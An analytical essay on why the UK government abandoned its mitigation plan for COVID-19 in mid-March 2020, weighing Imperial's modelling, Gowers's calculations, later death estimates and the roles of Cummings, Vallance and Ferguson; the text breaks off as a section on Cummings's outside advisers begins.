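# The UK's March 2020 change of COVID strategy and what it shows about outside analysis shifting government policy

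## The plan of early March 2020 and how it gave way to lockdown

In early March 2020 the British government planned to slow the spread of COVID-19 through the population so that hospitals could cope. It abandoned that plan between 13 and 16 March, and on 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered people to stay at home. Several groups have since claimed or received credit for the change: epidemiologists at Imperial College London, a few people around Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings, academics who protested in public, and bloggers in the rationalist community, who write about reasoning and had long worried about artificial intelligence. Some people who worry about AI now cite the episode as evidence that outsiders can change government policy quickly.

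### The advisers

Epidemic modellers, most of them academics, sat on SPI-M-O, a group that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE combined its sub-groups' work into one agreed view. Baroness Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, the report of the public inquiry she chairs, says that SAGE provides scientific advice but does not make policy. SAGE's participants debated the science, while observers from government departments could do little more than ask a question or clarify a point.

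Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired SAGE. They carried its conclusions to Johnson and to COBR, the committee in which ministers handle emergencies. A modeller with an alarming result therefore had to persuade colleagues on SPI-M-O and then SAGE, and rely on Vallance and Whitty to pass it on. The best-known modellers also emailed the two men directly, sometimes in the middle of the night.

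Cummings was outside this chain. In *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*, Cummings (2023) gives his title as Adviser to the Prime Minister and rejects the usual description of him as chief of staff. He could not hire officials, fire them or formally give them orders, and the weight of his requests depended on how much influence people thought he had with Johnson. By his own account, he had less influence after the December 2019 election than before it, with a partial exception from roughly 14 March to mid-May 2020.

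### Mitigation, suppression and herd immunity

R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no measures are in place. If R0 is 2.5, ten cases lead to 25 more, and those to about 62. As people recover and become immune, fewer contacts pass the virus on. If a share *p* of the population is immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case infects R0 × (1 − *p*) others. That number falls to one when *p* reaches a threshold of 1 − 1/R0, and past that point the epidemic declines without restrictions. Epidemiologists call this herd immunity. For an R0 of 2.5 the threshold is 60 per cent, which a population can reach through vaccination or infection.

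Mitigation means slowing an epidemic to lower its peak while accepting that the virus will spread through much of the population. Suppression means cutting contact between people until each case infects fewer than one other on average, so that the epidemic shrinks while most people are still susceptible. Suppression is hard to end because hardly anyone is immune, so the virus can spread rapidly again once restrictions are lifted.

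Preparing for a single peak of infections involves different work from preparing to suppress the virus. Warner (2023), in *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner*, illustrates this with a ministerial exercise held on 12 February. Warner, a data scientist working for Cummings in No 10, attended as an observer. The exercise had a fictional date of 14 April, with a single peak in May and 840,000 deaths expected over 16 weeks, and ministers dealt mainly with questions about health care and the management of deaths. He argues that if suppression had been the plan, the exercise would have had a fictional date weeks earlier, and ministers would have rehearsed decisions on testing, contact tracing and when to lock down. He admits that he worked this out with hindsight.

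### The plan of 3 March and the case for it

The UK government's *Coronavirus action plan* (2020) had four phases: contain, delay, research and mitigate. Containing meant finding early cases and tracing their contacts. Delaying meant slowing the spread once the virus had taken hold, to lower the peak and push it away from winter. The "mitigate" phase covered caring for the sick and keeping services running; what modellers call mitigation is closer to the "delay" phase. Few of the steps were commitments. When Johnson launched the plan, he described it as "the steps we could take at the right time" (quoted in Research Professional News' *UK coronavirus plan*). Ben Warner thinks he left a printed copy on a colleague's desk and asked in a note where the real plan was.

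*Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (Vallance, 2023) reproduces a graph on which officials drew the options as three curves. With no action, cases would rise to a very high peak in April or May. With several months of moderate measures, which ministers chose, the peak would be lower and the epidemic longer. With measures as strict as China's, there might be no major epidemic at first, but a large one could follow once the measures ended.

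The main reason was winter, when the NHS is busiest, and nobody expected a vaccine before early 2021. A paper that went to SAGE on 3 March favoured a flatter and longer epidemic "provided the epidemic is not extended into late autumn/winter". Two days later Ben Warner, taking notes at SAGE, listed overwhelming the NHS and pushing the peak into December as the two dangers. Research on the 1918 influenza pandemic had found that transmission picked up again when authorities relaxed their measures, which supported the fear of a rebound. As late as 13 March, SAGE agreed unanimously that an attempt to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak.

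The weak point in this reasoning was the assumption that hospitals could manage a flattened wave, which was the alternative to a suppressed wave and a dangerous rebound. Ben Warner's notes of a Cabinet Office meeting on 8 March record that somebody passed on new figures from the health department, which showed a need for 90,000 beds at the peak, with 7,000 available.

There was also doubt about whether people would comply, though it is less clear how much this mattered. The 3 March paper warned that high compliance over long periods "may be unachievable in the UK population", and Ben Warner remembers this as the general view. Vallance does not believe it shaped the policy of flattening the curve. *Where the science went wrong*, the historian Lawrence Freedman's (2020) analysis of SAGE's published minutes, describes the behavioural scientists as more hopeful than their colleagues. On 13 March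 SAGE agreed that the difficulty of keeping up a behaviour was no reason to delay a measure needed on epidemiological grounds.

The government had prepared for a flu pandemic for more than a decade and adapted those plans for the new virus, calling them "a useful starting point". Two committees of MPs later concluded in a joint inquiry that government experts had been fixated on influenza, The Independent reported in October 2021. The UK also lacked the means to do what South Korea was doing. Freedman notes that in mid-February Public Health England could trace the contacts of only five new cases a week and hoped at best to reach fifty.

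### Whether herd immunity was the aim

On 5 March Johnson told a television audience that one theory was to "take it on the chin, take it all in one go". Vallance says that neither he nor SAGE advised this. But on 12 March, standing beside Johnson, Vallance said that stopping everybody from catching the virus was impossible and "also not desirable because you want some immunity in the population". On the radio the next morning, he said the aim was to reduce and broaden the peak without suppressing it completely, and "to build up some degree of herd immunity as well". The phrase "herd immunity" became associated with the figure of 60 per cent, the share of the population then estimated to need immunity.

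BBC News' *Coronavirus* quotes a blunter statement of the plan, from notes of a briefing that NHS England's communications director gave to health organisations on the same day: "We want people to be infected with Covid-19". These are someone's notes of an official relaying what scientists had told him, so they are better evidence of how people understood the plan than of what the scientists advised.

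Vallance now regrets using the term "herd immunity". He calls immunity a by-product of flattening the curve, denies that there was a herd immunity strategy, and says SAGE always expected several waves. Freedman, citing the minutes, agrees that herd immunity was never an objective. He says SAGE simply understood that epidemics end with immunity, preferably from a vaccine. Cummings heads his account of the original policy "Plan A: single wave, herd immunity by September" and accuses Johnson of later pretending that this had never been the plan. The MPs concluded that early policy "amounted in practice" to seeking herd immunity.

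Much of this dispute is over the word "aim". Nobody has produced advice from SAGE to speed infections up. But as Ben Warner points out, only restrictions, a vaccine or immunity from infection could bring down a single flattened wave. There was no vaccine, suppression had been ruled out, and the moderate measures under discussion were meant to slow the epidemic. On 27 February SAGE thought such measures could delay or reshape the peak without changing the total number of infections, which in its worst case was 80 per cent of the population. Two days earlier it had discussed an Imperial College paper that raised the possibility of fine-tuning restrictions to allow enough transmission to reach the herd immunity threshold.

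Vallance says he expected the policy to produce only some population immunity, well below 60 per cent. A message to Cummings of 15 March supports his account, but the February discussions are hard to reconcile with it. The most likely explanation is that the plan relied on widespread infection but nobody was trying to maximise it.

### From 12 March to 23 March

On 10 March SAGE estimated that the country had 5,000 to 10,000 infected people and was four to five weeks behind Italy. On 12 March, when there were eight known deaths, Johnson announced the move from "contain" to "delay". He asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week and said that household isolation would probably follow in the next few weeks.

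At its meeting the next day, SAGE heard that the modellers' data had been running five to seven days late and that the epidemic was further along than they had thought. By 16 March SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every five or six days, and at that rate a lag of that length would make an epidemic look about half its true size. SAGE now wanted household isolation as soon as practically possible and warned that the NHS might need "more intensive actions" to cope. It had not yet abandoned the strategy, and at this same meeting it was unanimous about a second peak.

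On Saturday 14 March, Vallance and Whitty told Johnson that measures might have to start sooner than planned. The official note of the meeting presented this as speeding up the existing plan. In Johnson's office that day, Cummings and a small group set out a different plan on whiteboards; BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* gives Cummings's list of who was there. On Sunday, Vallance and Whitty wrote to Cummings that, on current data and worst-case assumptions, even isolating households and shielding the elderly would not keep the NHS within its limits. Ministers and officials met through the afternoon and agreed a package of measures for the next day. On Monday 16 March, the Imperial team published Report 9, which compared mitigation with suppression. The same day, SAGE called for more social distancing as soon as possible, and Johnson announced the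 package.

| Announced | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Seven days at home for anyone with symptoms | Advice |
| 16 March | Fourteen days at home for the whole household if one member has symptoms; home working where possible; no pubs, theatres or unnecessary contact | Advice |
| 18 March | Schools to close from 20 March | Closure, until further notice |
| 20 March | Pubs, restaurants, gyms and other places of leisure to close that night | Compulsory closure |
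| 23 March | Everyone to stay at home except for listed purposes; non-essential shops to close; no public gatherings of more than two | Lockdown, with legal force once legislation was in place |

The strategy changed between about 13 and 16 March, and the lockdown came a week later. Vallance sees the two as close together. He says the measures of 16 March differed from the later order in that they were voluntary, left schools open and did not force any businesses to close, and that he went to bed on 15 March believing the government had decided on a lockdown. He also denies that the policy changed at all. In his account, the objective was always to keep the NHS from collapsing, and suppression became the only way to do it. Cummings, who called the new course "Plan B", says that the single managed wave had been the policy and that he got Johnson to drop it.

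The second step, the legal order, was driven by different evidence. By 20 March ministers had mixed early data on whether people were following the advice. On 22 March the modellers were, in the words of a deputy chief medical officer, "of one mind" that the country needed extra measures immediately, and on 23 March SAGE judged that cases could exceed NHS capacity in London within ten days. The debate was no longer about whether suppression would lead to a worse winter. Someone who changed minds in Downing Street on 14 March may therefore deserve credit for the new strategy but not for the legal order, or the reverse.

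The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates from modelling that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, a figure that critics of the Inquiry dispute. It also says that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. Vallance thinks those restrictions may have brought the average number of people each case infected below one before the lockdown began.

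### Insiders and outsiders

Several of the people credited with the change were not outsiders, if an outsider is someone with no government post and no seat on a standing advisory committee. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, worked for a university but had attended SAGE since its first meeting on the virus, on 22 January. Steven Riley, another Imperial epidemiologist, belonged to SPI-M-O.

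Ben Warner was formally even more of an insider. He had joined No 10 as a special adviser the day after the 2019 election, reporting to Cummings. He had trained in physics and machine learning and was new to epidemics. From 13 February he attended almost every SAGE meeting as an observer. He spoke perhaps ten times in 18 months and learned mostly from side conversations with its members.

Cummings and his staff also called in Marc Warner, Ben's brother, who ran the data science company Faculty; Tim Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician whom Cummings credits with explaining the logic of exponential growth to him; and Demis Hassabis, who headed the AI company DeepMind. They were strictly outsiders, but they had unusual access. By Cummings's account, Marc Warner was in the room with the prime minister on 14 March, while an ordinary member of SPI-M-O was separated from him by two committees.

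Public critics had no such invitation. Among them were the 681 behavioural scientists and other academics who signed an open letter of 13 March. Vallance knew of the letter but thought its signatories had misunderstood the advice he was already giving. He says that by then he was convinced more measures had to come soon. Bloggers were the furthest from the decision. They held no official post, sat on no committee and were not called to Downing Street, so they could affect the decision only if somebody closer to it read them or if they helped to shift wider opinion.

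## What the models and calculations showed

The calculations behind the change of strategy ranged from a computer simulation of the whole population to five pages of arithmetic. By mid-March they all projected that the government's plan would require several times more intensive-care beds than the NHS had. Their estimates of deaths varied widely. Researchers who have since fitted models to the data still disagree about when infections began to fall.

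### Report 9

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted an older simulation built for influenza planning. They distributed simulated people across Great Britain according to population density, grouped them into households using census data, and assigned them to schools and workplaces of realistic size. In the simulation, about a third of transmission took place at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community. To test a measure, they reduced some contacts, increased others (for example, children kept out of school see more of their families) and ran the simulation again.

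Imperial College London's Report 9 used an R0 of 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. It assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. It also assumed that 4.4 per cent of infected people would need a hospital bed, that 30 per cent of those in hospital would need critical care, and that half of those in critical care would die.

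With no measures and no change in behaviour, the virus would infect 81 per cent of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. The herd immunity threshold for an R0 of 2.4 is 58 per cent, but an uncontrolled epidemic overshoots it because many people are still infectious when it reaches that point. The death toll follows almost directly from the inputs. If 81 per cent of 65 million people are infected, that is about 53 million infections, and a fatality rate of 0.9 per cent gives roughly 475,000 deaths. Estimating a toll of that size didn't require a simulation, but the simulation was useful for comparing measures.

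The best form of mitigation combined seven days' isolation for people with symptoms, 14 days' quarantine for their households, and social distancing for the over-70s. The researchers assumed compliance of 70 per cent with isolation, 50 per cent with quarantine and 75 per cent with distancing. Three months of these measures (four for the over-70s) cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds and halved deaths. When schools were closed as well, deaths fell by only about 30 per cent, because of the rebound that SAGE feared from strict temporary measures.

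Suppression needed everyone to keep their distance, cutting contacts outside home, school and work by three quarters. In the simulation, distancing and school closures started when new critical-care cases per week passed a threshold and stopped when those cases had fallen to a quarter of it. The ranges below come from varying the threshold between 60 and 400 cases a week.

| Strategy, with R0 at 2.4 | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak critical-care demand (surge capacity about 5,000 beds) |
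|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 beds |
| Best mitigation | About 250,000 | At least eight times capacity |
| Suppression with schools open | 85,000–98,000 over two years | 9,700–11,000 beds |
| Suppression with schools closed and household quarantine | 8,700–39,000 over two years | 1,200–4,900 beds |

The package Johnson announced on 16 March was closest to the simulation of suppression with schools open, in which patients still needed about twice the available beds. The strictest version kept demand within capacity but required distancing for roughly three quarters of the two years.

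The finding about hospitals was solid. Even with an R0 of 2.0, an uncontrolled epidemic would need 130,000 beds at its peak, and cutting that by two thirds would leave more than 40,000. The death estimates were less reliable. Ferguson and colleagues called the no-action case unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour without orders, but they did not include such changes in that case. Their estimate of 250,000 deaths under mitigation assumed that every patient would get treatment, which they acknowledged was impossible. They also did not consider economic or ethical implications.

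They concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Ferguson (2023) explains in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that "viable" meant keeping demand within NHS capacity, which had by then become the government's stated goal. He saw suppression as the least bad option. The goal could not have come from the simulation, and it was not part of earlier pandemic planning, which had assumed, sometimes without saying so, that doctors would ration care severely.

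### How much was new on 16 March

The same group had reached most of these bleak results two weeks earlier. On 2 March it compared possible measures in a set of tables, the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis' *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020). With an R0 of 2.4 and a death rate of 1 per cent, the group expected 488,000 deaths and a peak need for 101,000 critical-care beds if the country took no measures. The best packages of measures reduced expected deaths to about 305,000. The most intense package, which included closing schools, bars and restaurants, reduced the peak to 28,800 beds, nearly six times the surge capacity in Report 9.

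Between 2 and 16 March, the estimated death toll of an uncontrolled epidemic barely changed and that of a mitigated one fell, but estimated peak demand for critical care nearly doubled. Ferguson and colleagues said they had reached their conclusion only "in the last few days" because of this increase and firmer information about NHS capacity. Steven Riley, who co-wrote Report 9, rejects that account in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023). He argues that a death rate of 1 per cent, and the rate of hospital admission that went with it, had already settled what demand would be. The figures support his account, since half the demand in Report 9 would still have put a mitigated epidemic at least four times over capacity.

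The status of the figures did change. The group had presented its 2 March figures as a "reasonable worst case", and Ferguson thinks the label may have encouraged a gradual response, since people take a worst case to be unlikely almost by definition. By 16 March, the NHS was using the new hospital and ventilation rates as its central case, according to slides that the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis prepared for SAGE.

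The 2 March tables also contained no option for suppression. Every measure lasted three or four months, and none required the whole population to keep apart. In emails of about 11 March between Ferguson and Riley (2023), Ferguson said he had already modelled containment but that there had been "zero appetite" for community measures lasting more than three or four months.

Riley had been arguing for suppression since 1 March, when he drafted a paper that compared 464,000 deaths in a rapid wave with 148 under immediate suppression. *Low critical care capacity and high severity of COVID-19 …* (Riley, 2020) reproduces the later version he sent to SPI-M-O on 10 March. He used a much simpler model than Report 9's, with 66 million people mixing evenly, an R0 of 2.0 and no differences by age or place.

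Mitigation was attractive because the epidemic would be over in about seven months, but only if each case went on infecting about 1.3 others even after the hospitals had filled up. Riley thought that people would see less of each other once they knew there were no ventilators left. A fall in contact of only 23 per cent would bring 1.3 down to 1, and the epidemic would then stop growing without dying out. In his main version of this scenario, it lasted the full 18 months he modelled, 446,000 people died, and the country got 28 per cent of the way to herd immunity.

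Riley's death tolls are hard to take literally. He assumed that 5 per cent of infected people would die once critical care was full, which gave 1.7 million deaths for "successful" mitigation. On Report 9's figures, only about 1.3 per cent of infected people would need critical care, so a shortage of it could not by itself have raised the death rate that far. He reached his figure of 2,670 deaths under suppression by assuming that suppression would succeed. These problems do not affect his argument about behaviour, which has no equivalent in Report 9. Riley told the Inquiry that the switch did not require modelling, because other evidence, including the example of other countries, was enough.

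In the covering note of 16 March he added a point that doesn't depend on computer modelling. If infections are holding steady, each case is infecting one other person on average, whether intensive care is half full or nearly empty. Apart from any help from growing immunity, holding an epidemic at a high level therefore takes as much restriction as holding it at a low one, and leads to more deaths.

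### Gowers's arithmetic

Gowers reached the same conclusion without a simulation in *Questions about coronavirus policy* on 14 March. He wrote that he was not an epidemiologist and that nothing in his five pages would be new to Whitty or Vallance.

Gowers started from the 60 per cent threshold for herd immunity, which meant that about 40 million of the UK's 66 million people would have to catch the virus. If 2 per cent of them needed intensive care, which he considered very optimistic, there would be 800,000 patients. The country had around 4,000 intensive-care beds. Even if all of them were empty, each would have to take 200 patients, which would take about four years at a week per patient. As he understood it, the government wanted herd immunity by the next winter.

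His inputs were rough. The 2 per cent was more pessimistic than Imperial's figure, which works out at about 1.3 per cent. But with 1.3 per cent, 5,000 beds and the ten days in intensive care that Ferguson and colleagues assumed, treating everyone still takes nearly three years. R0 makes little difference, since raising it from 2.0 to 2.6 moves the herd immunity threshold only from 50 to 62 per cent. The plan would fit into six months only if the combined error were about sixfold. A better model would have changed the estimate but was very unlikely to reduce it from years to months, so the argument did not need a specialist model.

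Gowers inferred that there was no controlled middle course, because slowing the epidemic enough for hospitals to cope would take a great deal of social distancing, and for longer than suppression would require. He saw a choice between letting a very large number of people die untreated and imposing repeated spells of extreme distancing until a vaccine arrived.

Gowers argued that if the government was going to choose distancing, it should start at once. If cases double every *T* days, waiting *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d*/*T*). If strict measures then make cases halve at a steady rate, the infections and deaths that follow are larger by the same factor. The restrictions also have to last longer, because cases need more halvings to reach a safe level. For example, with a doubling time of 4.2 days and a halving time of seven, a two-week wait adds more than three weeks of restrictions.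 In the covering email, part of an exchange between Cummings and Gowers (2020), Gowers put the effect of a two-week delay at "a factor of 10-ish".

| Doubling time | Effect of waiting 14 days |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 2^(14/3) ≈ 25 times as many cases |
| 4.2 days | 2^(14/4.2) ≈ 10 times as many |
| 5 days | 2^(14/5) ≈ 7 times as many |

Ferguson now puts the doubling time in mid-March at between 3.7 and 4.2 days, which implies that the epidemic would grow by a factor of 10 to 14 in two weeks. SAGE's estimate on 16 March was five or six days, which implies a factor of 5 to 7. The mathematician's illustrative figure of four days was closer to Ferguson's current estimate than SAGE's was.

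Gowers left out the economic cost of restrictions, which he said he did not know how to estimate. He assumed that restrictions would work and that growth would continue at the same pace for as long as the government waited. The statistician Simon Wood criticises the second assumption in a blog post, *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2023). He argues that exponential growth describes only the very early stage of an epidemic, because people become more careful, the most sociable people catch the virus first and then stop passing it on, and a seasonal virus spreads less easily as the weather improves. This is a fair objection to the tenfold figure, but it matters much less for the calculation about beds, which does not use the growth rate.

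### Estimates made after the event

The Inquiry estimated that there would have been 23,000 fewer deaths if lockdown had come a week earlier. It based this figure on evidence from Ferguson and a study by Knock and colleagues, also from the Imperial team. Knock and colleagues divided the population of seven English regions by age and stage of illness, and adjusted their model to match records of deaths, hospital patients and test results from March to December 2020. When they reran it with earlier measures, deaths in England up to 1 July fell by 48 per cent, which the Inquiry converted into a number of deaths.

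The Office for Statistics Regulation, in its February 2026 letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, said the Inquiry had overstated the certainty of this result by writing that modelling "has established" it. The regulator also found that the Inquiry's summary risked misleading readers by presenting the figure as the effect of a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah agreed that "established" was too definitive, but said the study had not made its treatment of the voluntary measures clear. He stood by the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence.

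The 48 per cent is therefore an estimate of what England lost by taking both steps late, and it does not isolate what the legal order added to the advice. It assumes that people would have responded in the same way a week earlier, when they had heard of fewer deaths. It also depends heavily on method. With cases doubling every 4.2 days, Gowers's arithmetic would give a reduction of 69 per cent for the same one-week shift.

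Wood and Wit, in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model and found "no sound basis" for using it to estimate deaths under a different timetable. The original model allowed the contact rate to change course only at 12 chosen dates, tied to government announcements and measures, with straight lines in between. Wood and Wit used a smooth curve that could bend at any date to fit the data, and corrected the assumed delays between infection, symptoms and admission to hospital. In the original, R, the average number of people each case infects, stayed above one until just before lockdown, but in their version it had probably fallen below one some days earlier.

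Wood had obtained a similar result by working backwards from deaths, which are recorded more reliably than confirmed cases. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical delay of about 23 days between infection and death. Deaths had peaked by 10 April, and counting back 23 days gives 18 March. In his blog post, Wood puts the peak of infections between 15 and 18 March. As supporting evidence, he cites a survey that asked people when their symptoms had started, a drop in calls to the NHS 111 helpline, and phone data showing that people were mixing much less. Sweden's infections peaked a couple of days later, without a lockdown.

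This is good evidence that the order of 23 March did not start the decline. It is weaker evidence about the advice of 16 March, because estimates of the peak fall on both sides of that date. The exact day is hard to recover because deaths from a single day's infections are spread over several weeks. Wood says he has "no idea" how much each cause contributed, and he and Wit deny that their result shows lockdowns had no effect. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry takes a different view of the order in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), maintaining that without a mandatory lockdown the growth in transmission would have caused an unacceptable loss of life.

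Other critics doubt that anyone can know how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved. In *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*, Phillips reports that Oliver Johnson, a mathematician at Bristol, found errors in the Inquiry's inferences from modelling. Phillips worked as a scientist in No 10 from April 2020 and shares Cummings's low opinion of the Inquiry. He also quotes Tom Whipple of The Times: "We can't say that 23,000 would have been saved by an earlier lockdown." Whipple argues that confident calculations of lives saved often assume that, unless ordered not to, people would carry on as usual while thousands died. On 9 March, Riley had made much the same point about behaviour, as a reason to expect mitigation to fail. Some evidence for it comes from Sweden. According to Wood and colleagues, an Imperial report projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths under a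 policy like Sweden's, but about 6,000 occurred.

The change of strategy very probably saved lives, since the plan it replaced would have overwhelmed the hospitals on any reasonable set of inputs. The number saved is harder to estimate. Subtracting the actual deaths from Report 9's 250,000 would assume that people would have kept meeting each other while hospitals turned patients away. The figure of 23,000 is an estimate of the lives lost because the government acted a week late, not the number saved by acting when it did. By Gowers's method, bringing effective measures forward by three days would reduce later infections by 39 per cent if cases were doubling every 4.2 days. If Wood is right that growth had almost stopped by 16 March, the benefit was much smaller, and the benefit of the legal order a week later was smaller still.

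## What government records and witnesses show about who changed the policy

The people involved in the change of strategy left many messages, emails, minutes and photographs of whiteboards. Most of them have also testified since, with reputations to defend. The records from March 2020 are far from complete, but they deserve more weight than the testimony because the people who wrote them did not yet know which side of the argument would look foolish.

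Cummings compiled a bundle of messages for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry after losing access to his No 10 email, so it contains only what he had kept and chose to send. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the thematic volume of her report, says SAGE's official minutes were written as a consensus statement and left out minority opinions. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, remembers the meeting of 13 March as "sometimes tense and heated" and finds little sign of that in the minutes. Jeremy Farrar, who was also there, emailed Vallance the next day to ask whether the minutes conveyed the urgency of the discussion. Ministers settled the package of measures in meetings on Sunday 15 March, but Vallance says his office holds only a list of the decisions from those meetings, which doesn't show who persuaded whom.

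### The messages and the whiteboards

On 3 March Cummings told Lee Cain, Johnson's director of communications, that the prime minister didn't think the virus was "a big deal" and expected something like swine flu. By 12 March he was pressing Johnson hard. At 7.48 that morning he wrote that the Cabinet Office had no plans and that between 100,000 and 500,000 people would die. At 8.47 that evening he wrote that the danger was "being late and the nhs implodes like zombie apocalypse film" rather than moving a week early.

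These warnings were about pace. That morning Cummings demanded that people with cold or flu symptoms stay at home, a step that was already part of the plan and that Johnson announced the same day. Cummings did not ask Johnson in either message to give up the single managed wave, which senior officials were still defending. Cummings alleges that at a meeting that month Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary, suggested that Johnson go on television and compare the plan to chickenpox parties. The BBC reports that Cummings told Sedwill to drop the analogy, citing Ben Warner's point that this virus was spreading exponentially and killing people.

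The first sign of a different strategy in Cummings's bundle dates from Friday 13 March. A photograph stamped 8.08 pm shows a whiteboard in Johnson's office that Cummings says he filled in with Ben Warner and Imran Shafi, Johnson's private secretary for health. One line reads "Who do we not save?" According to the BBC's annotated guide to the photograph, *Dominic Cummings*, the names at the top of the whiteboard include Johnson, Vallance and Whitty as well as Cummings's circle.

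That evening Cummings wrote to a WhatsApp group that included Johnson, Vallance, Whitty and the health secretary, Matt Hancock. He suggested that on Monday they go through the "full plan up to full lock down if necessary", in time to prevent a collapse like Italy's. This is the best piece of evidence for his account because he named a full lockdown ten days before Johnson ordered one, in front of people who could have contradicted him, and Vallance himself quotes the exchange.

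On Saturday Marc Warner drew a second board for what Cummings calls "the crucial meeting" with Johnson. Friday's board was leaning against the wall. In his account of that Saturday, Vallance mentions only the morning meeting at which he and Whitty briefed Johnson. The photographs are good evidence of what the group argued, but they don't show how much of it was new to Johnson or what he decided when he heard it.

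### When Imperial's results reached officials

Ferguson says he never met or corresponded with a minister during the pandemic. His results reached the government through SAGE and emails to officials, starting well before Report 9.

On 21 February he warned Whitty and Vallance that Britain needed a strategy for local transmission or risked being "bounced" into copying Italy. Whitty thought it premature to talk about ending containment. Four days later SAGE discussed an Imperial simulation that included measures strong enough to bring R below one. Whitty immediately raised the worry about winter. For the next two weeks SAGE asked the modellers, who had a model that could test suppression, for ways of flattening the curve that would avoid a second peak.

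SAGE received projections of deaths and hospital demand on 3 March, with a summary paper warning that in the reasonable worst case demand would "greatly exceed supply" however well the measures worked. On 10 March Ferguson asked the No 10 officials at SAGE whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He then emailed Ben Warner that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation and find its consequences unacceptable in the middle of a national crisis. He wrote that if ministers could not accept the numbers, "that message needs to come down from the top now".

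Imperial's warning had therefore reached No 10 six days before Report 9 and three days before the first whiteboard. This weakens both the idea that Report 9 came as a revelation and the idea that Cummings's group worked out the danger independently of the official scientists. Ben Warner had been hearing about it at SAGE and reading about it in emails.

But Ferguson was not recommending lockdown. In the same email he wrote that massive social distancing "could be worse than the disease". He did not argue strongly for suppression before 13 March, partly because he believes scientific advisers should not determine policy, and partly because he doubted the country could keep up such measures until a vaccine arrived.

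When Imperial published the paper on Monday 16 March, officials already had its conclusion. On Saturday, Ferguson's team had made slides for Vallance that compared mitigation with suppression, and Ferguson believes ministers saw them on Sunday. At 3.36 on Sunday morning, he emailed Whitty and Vallance the minimum measures that would keep hospitals within their limits: isolating cases, closing schools and universities, and cutting contacts outside home and work by at least 75 per cent. Vallance received a draft of the paper on Monday morning, after ministers had agreed the package.

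Vallance says that Report 9 confirmed a view he already held and did not change the policy, though he allows that the press coverage may have made it influential. The dates support his account of the report itself. But the research behind it had been reaching the same few officials for three weeks and was much of the reason he already held that view.

### The chief advisers' weekend

SAGE's meeting on Friday 13 March unsettled the plan more than its minutes suggest. The group learned that the epidemic was further ahead than anyone had thought. When Ferguson deliberately asked the NHS England representatives whether the health service could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios that SAGE had reviewed, they said no. NHS staff had told him this informally, but he had never heard them say it at SAGE. The minutes contain only the milder warning about "more intensive actions". John Edmunds,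 a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, had also brought a paper on repeated short lockdowns and tried to put it before the meeting.

The timings below come from Vallance's statement and Cummings's bundle.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 13 March, 8.08 pm | Cummings photographs the first whiteboard |
| Friday evening | Cummings proposes going through a plan "up to full lock down if necessary" |
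| Saturday morning | Vallance emails Ferguson, Edmunds and Graham Medley, co-chair of SPI-M-O: "I want to push for faster action" |
| Saturday | Marc Warner's whiteboard goes before Johnson |
| Sunday, 12.31 am | Medley warns Vallance and Whitty that within days there will be enough infections to overload the NHS in three weeks |
| Sunday, 3.36 am | Ferguson sends his minimum list of measures |
| Sunday, 10.24 am | Vallance tells Johnson's WhatsApp group that the country will need "stricter quarantine and social distancing" |
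| Sunday, 11.12 am | Vallance and Whitty email Cummings a staged set of measures |
| Sunday afternoon | Ministers and officials agree the package for Monday |

The official scientists were clearly moving towards stricter measures for their own reasons. Their emails that weekend are about late data, intensive-care beds and doubling times. Vallance would very probably have asked for stricter measures on Sunday morning even if Cummings had not been involved.

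His claim that the policy never changed is harder to accept. On Sunday afternoon Ferguson wrote to him and Whitty about "the inevitable policy pivot". On Monday SAGE's minutes recorded that its advice had changed, though only on how quickly to add measures. SAGE was not certain that the measures under consideration would be enough, and it decided to base its advice on what the NHS needed rather than on the limited evidence about whether the public would comply.

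Vallance and Whitty's email to Cummings also proposed a more gradual approach than Ferguson's email to them. They wanted to introduce household quarantine, shield the elderly and actively encourage social distancing that week, and possibly close venues. They reserved school closures and the 75 per cent cut in contacts in case the first measures fell short. Vallance says he went further in person, telling Sunday's meeting that the country needed an urgent lockdown, and later got a message that the health department and the Cabinet Office were "incandescent" with him. On Monday he argued for a lockdown in London at least, and he recalls that the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, opposed doing anything more there. If his memory is right, the government's chief scientist was asking for at least as much as Cummings was, and the resistance came from departments and ministers.

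### What Cummings and his outside advisers added

Cummings told MPs in May 2021 that he had pushed for the official plan to be dropped, but had acted too late. He gave much the same account to the Inquiry in 2023. Part of it can be checked against the emails between Cummings and Gowers (2020), because neither man was writing for an audience.

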